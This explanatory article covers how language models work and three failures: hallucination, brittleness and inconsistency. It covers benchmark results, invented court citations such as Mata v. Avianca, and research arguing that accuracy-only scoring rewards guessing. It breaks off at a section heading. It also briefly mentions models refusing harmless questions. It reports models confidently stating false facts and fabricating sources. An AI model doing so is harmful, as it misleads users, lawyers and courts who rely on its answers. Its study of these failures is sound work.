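# Live demonstrations of neural network weaknesses: hallucination, brittleness and inconsistent answers

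## How neural networks answer, and three ways they fail

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks recognise faces and road signs, translate, draw pictures and write the replies of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. They also fail in ways that an audience can see within a minute. A chatbot can confidently state a falsehood (hallucination), change its answer after a trivial change to the question (brittleness), or give incompatible answers when asked the same question twice (inconsistency). Understanding how a network produces an answer makes these three failures easier to tell apart.

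The program turns its input into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and reads the output off the last one. The multipliers are the network's weights, or parameters, and a large network has billions of them. They start as random numbers. During training, the program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network also gives usable outputs for inputs it wasn't trained on.

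A network stores whatever it retains from its examples in those weights. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small text-writing networks to measure how much the weights can hold. They estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for the GPT family, the design behind ChatGPT. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of such estimates at 2 to 4 bits. The networks in the 2025 experiment had at most 1.5 billion parameters, but if the 3.6-bit figure also applies to a model with 400 billion, that model could hold about 180 gigabytes, a small fraction of the text it trains on. The network also has no separate store of checked facts to consult. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe that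 a plain database of publication titles, filled from the same training data, would be more reliable.

The output of a network's last layer depends on its task. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, so its only possible error is picking the wrong label. A generative model produces new text or images, which aren't limited to a fixed list. Both kinds of model can be brittle, but only a generative model can make something up, such as the title of a book that doesn't exist.

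### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It is given a prompt to continue, such as "The dog chased". Software first splits the prompt into tokens, the units the model reads and writes, which are often words or parts of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for non-specialists, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token becomes a long row of numbers. As the rows pass through the network's layers, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each row, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "deposited money".

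The network uses the last row to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a worked example in which the candidates after "The dog chased" are "cat" with a probability of 0.659, "ball" with 0.242 and "car" with 0.099. The program then draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. About two runs in three continue with "cat", and one in ten with "car". The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation on the longer text until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

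The probability of a complete reply is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so each factor depends on all the earlier tokens, including those the model produced. If the model picks "car", the rest of the sentence will be about a dog and a car.

*Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) notes that in practice language models do not always pick the most likely token. One reason, according to Barolo, is that always doing so produces dull, repetitive text. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

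These probabilities describe how the text is likely to continue, not whether a statement is true, and no step in the loop checks the reply against the real world. Many chatbots can search the web, but the search results enter the prompt as more tokens, which the model processes in the same loop.

A language model learns its weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, 1 to 20 trillion tokens by Krishnamurthy's count, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed more likely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Post-training then adjusts the model to behave as an assistant, largely by rewarding replies that human raters or automatic checks score well. Developers also use this stage to make the model follow instructions,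 decline dangerous requests and hallucinate less.

### Three comparisons

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. People detect it by comparing the output with the facts or with a source in the model's prompt. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, distinguishes these two checks, which can give different results. If a news report gives the wrong year for an election and a model's summary corrects it without saying so, the summary is factually right but doesn't match its source. Gibberish and spelling mistakes do not count as hallucinations, because they are not plausible statements.

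A neural network is brittle when its output changes because of a difference in the input that should not matter, such as a typing error, a synonym or a change to a photograph too faint to see. A demonstrator can show this by comparing the outputs for two inputs, often without knowing the correct answer. Someone has to judge that the difference should not matter, and that judgement can be wrong. For example, "Who is the president?" and "Who was the president?" differ by one word but need different answers.

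To test for inconsistency, the tester keeps the input the same and checks whether two outputs are incompatible, not just different. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that draws several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same (two answers share a group if each implies the other), and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group. But when the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the method raised a false alarm by putting "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, although they can both be true. The answers did conflict when a model was asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes named the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. Someone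 with no medical knowledge could tell that one of these answers had to be wrong, but not which.

Sampling makes it easy to mistake inconsistency for brittleness. A model that answers differently after a change of wording might have answered differently anyway, so a tester has to run each wording several times and see whether the mix of answers shifts. Two inputs are the same only if everything the model reads is the same. A chatbot may add text that the user never sees, such as standing instructions or notes from earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question may be sending the model different prompts.

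### Ignorance, refusals and broken software

No model has every answer in its weights. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but by Barolo's account its training data ended on 30 September 2024, so without a search it has no information about later events. A reply that admits this is an abstention, which is none of the three failures, while a reply that invents an answer is a hallucination. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. Each confidently gave a different wrong expansion, where a careful human assistant would have said "I don't know" or asked for the context.

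A comparison by OpenAI puts numbers on the difference. It sorted the replies of two of its models to SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions, into right, wrong and abstained:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The two models had similar accuracy, each answering fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly. The o4-mini model gave false answers to nearly all of the remaining questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave false answers to only a third of them.

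A refusal is another kind of abstention, in which the model declines a request it may well be able to meet, usually because post-training steers it away from the subject. A refusal is not a hallucination, because it contains no false claim about the world. It can still expose brittleness. For example, a model might refuse a harmless question and then answer it after the user replaces one word with a synonym, even though there is no good reason for the output to change.

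Some failures come from the surrounding software rather than the model. Barolo describes ChatGPT as an app around a GPT model, with fixed instructions, safety filters and tools for memory. Any of these can break, and so can the internet connection. An error message, a blank screen or a reply that stops in the middle of a word usually points to such a fault, and the model may have computed a good answer that never arrived. The audience at a product launch often cannot tell whether the model or the software failed, but an engineer can find out by looking at the text that went into the model and the text that came out.

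### Three wrong birthdays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, a language model of about 600 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 11 May 2025 the researchers asked it, "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts the model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, because Kalai, who was one of the researchers, has his birthday in autumn.

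Each reply is a hallucination. The birthday is in autumn, but the replies give the third of July (or the seventh of March, if read in the American order), the fifteenth of June and New Year's Day. The replies also pass as statements of fact, because the prompt asked for a date only "if you know", so giving one amounts to claiming to know it. Having no record of a researcher's birthday is ordinary ignorance, and the prompt's wording allowed the model to admit it.

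The replies are inconsistent with one another. A person has only one birthday, so even a spectator who had never heard of Kalai could tell that at least two of the dates were wrong. The generation loop probably explains why the dates differ, since each run can draw a different date when none is much more probable than the others. The example does not show brittleness, because the prompt never changed. To test for brittleness, the researchers would have needed a second wording and several runs of each.

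The model may not have received exactly the same input each time, because the researchers used the DeepSeek app, which may have added its own text to the question. Nothing in their account suggests that this text differed between attempts. Three replies from a model in use in spring 2025 also do not establish a failure rate for that model or any later one.

Two days earlier, the same researchers had asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each model gave a different title, university and year, and none of the titles or years was correct. These answers were also hallucinations, but the disagreement between them was not inconsistency, which has to occur within a single model.

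### The same wrong answer every time

If DeepSeek-V3 had returned "03-07" at every attempt, each reply would still have been a hallucination, because the date is false. But the answers would have been consistent, so a spectator who didn't know the true date would have had no reason to suspect them. Many would have taken the repetition as a sign that the model knew the date.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such cases self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question a model got wrong, they took its most likely answer and drew 15 more at random. If all 16 meant the same thing, they counted the error as self-consistent. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.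 These models are now old, so the trend may not hold for current ones. The sample of answers is also small, so a model may not repeat a self-consistent error every time. A model that gives one wrong answer in 95% of draws will still give it in all 15 draws almost half the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46).

Checks that look for disagreement among a model's answers are almost bound to miss self-consistent errors, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues tested one such check, which groups answers by meaning, on four models. They scored how well it ranked wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

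Researchers disagree about whether "hallucination" should cover both arbitrary errors and consistent ones. Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to group them. They reserve "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, and treat separately the case where a model is reliably wrong because its training data repeated a common misconception. The distinction is useful to anyone repairing a model, because the causes differ. But a viewer of a demonstration sees only the output, and cannot tell a misconception in the training data from guesses that happened to match. The viewer therefore has to check the answer against the facts first, and treat agreement between runs as a separate question. Asking a different model helps more than asking the same one again. Llama 3.1-70B consistently repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

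## What hallucination is and how often it happens

A tester can check a model's statements against a text in its prompt or against the world, and some statements fail both checks. Suppose a travel article gives the Eiffel Tower's opening year as 1899 instead of 1889, and a model's summary of the article gives it as 1879. The summary's date fails both checks. If the summary also adds that it rained on opening day, a tester who has only the article must mark that claim as unsupported, even if it is true.

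*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "in-context" hallucination, where a statement conflicts with the supplied text, from "in-parameter" hallucination, where a statement doesn't match the knowledge stored in the model's weights. Nobody can read the weights as a list of facts, so testers usually check statements of the second kind against facts about the world. Fan and colleagues doubt that in-context errors measure only hallucination. A model told to use only the supplied text may bring in outside knowledge because it follows instructions badly, which is a different weakness from making things up.

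False statements about the world also have different origins. When GPT-4o gave a wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, it was probably inventing a detail. A model that claims astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon is repeating a mistake that many people have written down. Correcting the training text might fix the Great Wall error, but an invented title appears in no document that could be corrected.

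Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors such as 1 + 1 = 3 and errors learned from outdated or skewed training data from their definition of hallucination. The Great Wall claim is a hallucination under the broader definition used here, but not under theirs. Their definition is hard to apply because testers rarely know what a model's training data contained.

### The dispute over the word

The term "hallucination" spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, the New York Times and many other outlets began using it for chatbots' errors, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense in 2023. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. Critics object that the term misdescribes the error and suggests a mind with senses, since a language model perceives nothing when it continues a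 text.

Some of them prefer "confabulation", the neurological term for what some patients with memory damage do. Asked about a day they can't remember, these patients give a fluent, invented account without intending to deceive anyone. The comparison fits a model that lacks a fact and produces a plausible substitute. It fits the Great Wall error less well, because there the model learned something false. This is why Farquhar and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for wrong answers that are also arbitrary. The term also suggests a malfunction, although the same token-by-token process produces a model's true and false statements.

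Others prefer "bullshit", in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it in *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt's liar wants to lead people away from the truth, whereas his bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, only whether it has the effect he wants. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), argue that this describes chatbots, since developers build them to produce convincing text. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. On this view, a chatbot's correct answers are bullshit too, because it produces them with the same indifference.

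The charge that models are indifferent to truth is more convincing for pretraining, where the only goal is to predict the next token, than for post-training, which partly rewards correct answers. Evidence also suggests that models respond to the limits of what they have stored. Fan and colleagues asked several models about obscure but real artworks and research papers, and about ones the researchers had made up. The models declined to answer more often when the item was made up. If their replies had no connection to what they had stored, the refusal rates should have been the same. A defender of Frankfurt's term can reply that a trained habit of saying "I don't know" is still not a concern for truth. Counting errors can't settle that disagreement, because it is about whether concern for truth requires a motive or only reliable behaviour.

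The choice of word affects what a tester would count. "Confabulation" in the narrow sense leaves out learned misconceptions, and "bullshit" includes correct answers. "Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but people who measure errors mostly use it for the false and unsupported statements that matter to a reader.

### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A program drew the questions from authoritative publications, removed ambiguous ones and tried the rest on leading models to make sure they were hard. The models have to answer from their weights, without documents or a web search. Their prompt tells them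 that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

Another language model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the three main measures are:

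accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so a model can only gain by guessing. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer.

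Two imaginary models, each answering 100 questions with no partially correct replies, show how far these measures can diverge:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 28 | 5 |
| Abstained | 12 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Net score | 32 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 70% (28 of 40) | 9% (5 of 55) |
| Wrong share of the answers given | 32% (28 of 88) | 10% (5 of 50) |

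Model A answers more questions correctly, but model B has the better net score because it rarely gives a false answer. Model A's hallucination rate is 70% because it gave false answers to 28 of the 40 questions that it failed to get right. It gave false answers to 28% of all the questions, and 32% of the answers it gave were false.

A model can have a high hallucination rate even if it makes few errors. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and one abstention has a rate of 90%, because it gave wrong answers to 9 of the 10 questions it didn't answer correctly. A model with 10 right answers, 45 wrong ones and 45 abstentions has a rate of only 50%, but gives five times as many wrong answers.

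### The leading models in November 2026

On 1 November 2026, a different model led on each measure in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% of answers correct. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

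The net score is the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 69%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and abstained or was only partially correct on the remaining 37% or so.

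For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more false ones. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a false answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. That could be true in a pub quiz but is unlikely to be true for questions about drug doses. Despite its 4%, Argon was not among the top three on net score, which means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

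These scores are far better than those of a year earlier. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that abstained from every question would have come fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%.

The current version of the test is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, which lowered most scores. The models don't seem to have memorised the public questions, since scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. The results still describe hard questions answered without a search. Ordinary chatbot users should see fewer errors, because they ask easier questions and often have web search switched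 on.

### When a model has to cite its sources

HalluHard, a test that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, is closer to how people use chatbots for professional work. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three rounds. The tested model must write full answers and cite a source for its factual claims.

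A long answer is harder to check than a date. To check answers in law, research and medicine, a language model first extracts each claim and its citation. It then searches the web in up to five rounds, opens the cited pages and PDFs, and selects the relevant passages. It decides whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim, and a claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. The second test catches errors that the first would miss. For example, one model cited a real paper on the question set SimpleQA and wrote that the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to the paper, the answers must not change over time.

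For coding, the checker reads the whole reply and looks for invented packages, imports and functions. The coding figures are therefore shares of replies, while the others are shares of claims. These are the rates for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Subject | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% |
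| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search halved the average hallucination rate, but almost all of the improvement came in research and medicine, and the rate for coding rose slightly. With search, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in "thinking" mode fell from 53.8% to 38.2%, though the model did slightly worse on law.

On the research questions, search was much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false accounts of real ones. With search, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of its claims. For GPT-5.2 in thinking mode with search, the source failed to support 51.6% of claims. These failures happened partly because the models often couldn't open the PDFs they found, so they cited papers without having the full text.

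The 60% average for Opus 4.5 includes true claims attributed to the wrong paper, so it is not the share of its claims that were false. Without web search, the model had to recall both the fact and its source from its weights. Fan and colleagues also chose subjects where details are scarce, and half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

The automatic checker also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims by hand, and the checker agreed with them 97% of the time on whether a reference was correct but only 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a reference supported the claim. Differences of a few percentage points between models therefore deserve little weight. The newest models Fan and colleagues tested date from late 2025, so their figures don't describe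 Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

In these conversations, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came back in later ones, depending on the model and subject. The model processes the whole conversation before each reply, including its own mistakes, and hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on in subjects that required citations. They fell in coding, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed the task from building a program to fixing one function.

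GPT-5's measured hallucination rate varies widely between tests. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family, without web browsing, on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented subjects. GPT-5 averaged 71.8% on HalluHard, and on AA-Omniscience it hallucinated on 81% of the questions it didn't get right. All three figures can be correct because the tests ask different questions and count different things.

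### Invented citations in court

Courts provide some of the best records of what happens when people rely on these answers, because a judge or an opposing lawyer may look up every case that a filing cites. Laboratory tests can't show these consequences. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, collects the resulting decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. One of its earliest entries is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers cited at least six judicial decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm.

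At the end of 2025 the database held about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, as reported by Vaquill AI (2026), a company that writes about legal technology. The firm LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 individual errors and found that 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misdescribed real cases, and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

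These numbers are counts, and they can't be turned into a failure rate because the database has no complete record of either failures or trials. Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, apart from some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. The list therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. No one knows how many filings people wrote with AI, or how many citations those filings contained.

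The number of court filings drafted with AI is unknown, which matters because it has probably grown fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the complaints that its researchers examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. If lawyers use AI ten times as often and it invents half as many citations per filing, the number of invented citations rises fivefold. The use of AI is also hard to estimate. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

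A falling count is just as hard to interpret. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Models may have improved, lawyers may have started checking their citations, or judges may have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British list of confirmed and suspected cases, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. He places 64% of them in a category made up mostly of people without a lawyer, and 18% in one for lawyers and law firms. The list doesn't include the filings that each group got right, so these percentages don't show that people without a lawyer are more likely to file a fake citation. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026)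 warns against drawing such conclusions.

To calculate a hallucination rate, researchers have to count correct citations as well as hallucinated ones. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, a setback after the large improvement from GPT-3.5 to the early GPT-4o models. Specialised tools that look up legal documents before answering have also made errors, at rates of 17% to 33% according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

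Even an error rate of 6.57% per citation is a serious problem over a whole document. If errors were independent, about half of briefs with ten citations would contain at least one bad one (1 − 0.9343¹⁰ ≈ 0.49). Errors may instead cluster in briefs on obscure points of law, which would leave more briefs clean and put several bad citations in others.

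## Why language models hallucinate

In *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues argued that language models hallucinate because pretraining leaves them guessing wherever they lack a fact, and the tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing. They argued that a model would invent things even if its training text contained no errors. Mistakes in the training text can't explain inventions such as the court decisions that ChatGPT made up and lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca*.

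### Judging statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues showed that a model that learns to predict text in general will produce errors. Models that haven't learned this can easily avoid stating falsehoods, for example by replying "I don't know" to everything or by copying random passages from an error-free training text. To show that errors follow from learning to predict text, they compared the task of producing valid statements with the task of telling valid statements from false ones.

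We can divide all plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. We assume that the training text contains only valid ones. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

Now give the model a test. Half of the items are valid texts, which turn up as often as they do in the training text, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the text gets the label "valid". Otherwise it gets the label "error". The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, for "is it valid". Theorem 1 connects the two rates:

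err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because false texts make up only half of the test. Each false text that the model labels "valid" therefore accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.

The model can also label valid texts "error". Valid texts make up only half of the test, so they are twice as common in the training text. A well-fitted model gives its low-probability texts about the same total probability as they have in the training text. But each valid text among them gets at most 1/|E|, so most of that total must go to false texts.

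The two subtracted terms allow for the slack in that last step. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. A person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is about 0.003, or twice that if "I don't know" also counts as valid. For a true-or-false question, the ratio is 1 and the theorem sets no minimum.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it labels "valid" and the share of the training text they make up. A weather forecaster passes a similar check if the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the model gave those texts too much or too little probability overall, scaling their probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions, so training tends to correct the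 error.

If a model mislabels 10% of the test items, the ratio is 0.003, and δ is 0.01, then at least 18.7% of the texts the model generates are false (0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01).

The theorem is useful because researchers already know a lot about why classifiers fail. One reason is that the model may be a poor fit for the task. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so such a model makes the same prediction for both, even though the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". It therefore gets at least half of these sentences wrong.

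Current models have a similar problem with spelling. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Intermediate steps don't help with a stranger's birthday, because the date can't be worked out from the name.

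### Facts that appear only once

How often a model has to guess depends on how many facts its training text leaves out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share. Suppose a naturalist records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species that isn't in the notebook yet.

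The same estimate works for birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of further, similar questions will be about people whose birthdays never appear. A guessed date for one of these people is wrong 364 times out of 365. A calibrated model also gives dates about as often as the training text does, so it can't abstain whenever a name is new. It will therefore hallucinate on roughly 20% of birthday questions. The people whose birthdays appear once are used only to estimate how many birthdays are missing, so the errors don't have to involve them.

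Kalai and colleagues give the exact bound in Theorem 3. If sr is the share of the N training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, then with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N shrinks as the training set grows. With an sr of 20% and perfect calibration, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion. The researchers also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to sr, so nobody could raise the bound much.

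Country capitals appear many times in the training text. Almost none appears only once, so sr is close to zero and the lower bound on errors is negligible. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. But a low sr doesn't guarantee accuracy. The title of a book or an article usually appears on several web pages, yet models are notorious for inventing references, perhaps because a network stores such lists less reliably than a database does.

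The theorem makes simplifying assumptions: each fact is random and has only one wording, and users' questions follow the same pattern as those in the training text. The researchers expect more errors in real conditions and report that a follow-up study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirmed the relationship. But the theorem applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model abstain far more often than its training text does. So the theory of pretraining can't explain why finished chatbots still guess.

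### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models report accuracy, which rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even a birthday picked at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Web search doesn't change this, because a model that finds nothing still scores better by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

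Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance might get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a change that makes a model more careful can appear to make it worse.

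Teachers have long discouraged guessing by taking off points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A guess then earns, on average:

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so guessing pays only if p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, so any guess is worthwhile. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 raises it to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With a penalty of 3, a model that is right three times out of four gains an average of 0.75 points per question and loses 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so it breaks even. A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving nothing for a wrong answer and t points for an abstention, where t is the threshold as a fraction.

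Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, an approach they call an open rubric. Without the rule, the question doesn't indicate whether caution or a best guess will score better. A model tuned for a penalty of 1 point per error would score lower than one that guesses more when errors carry no penalty, and lower than one that abstains more when the penalty is 9 points. If the prompt states the rule, a single model can adjust its answers and do well in every case. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. Good results under stated rules may therefore not carry over to everyday conversations.

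### An experiment with a simple check

In February 2026 the researchers tested whether the scoring rule affects which model looks better. They used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and four leading models from 2025. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It kept the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention the scoring. The share of wrong answers is the difference between two published figures, accuracy and accuracy minus errors.

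| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the check, GPT-5 gave about 7 fewer correct answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Most users would probably accept that trade, but the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

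The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty. For GPT-5, it raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.30 at a penalty of 1, and from 0.50 to 0.51 with no penalty. When there was no penalty, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so each model chose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed.

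Stating the rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But the models were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better if they had answered nothing.

These results support the claim that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. The researchers changed only the prompts and the scoring, so the results don't show whether a model trained under stated penalties would hallucinate less in normal use. They also don't show how much of today's hallucination comes from developers trying to raise accuracy scores, which would require comparing models trained with different goals.

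### The objection that models have no contact with facts

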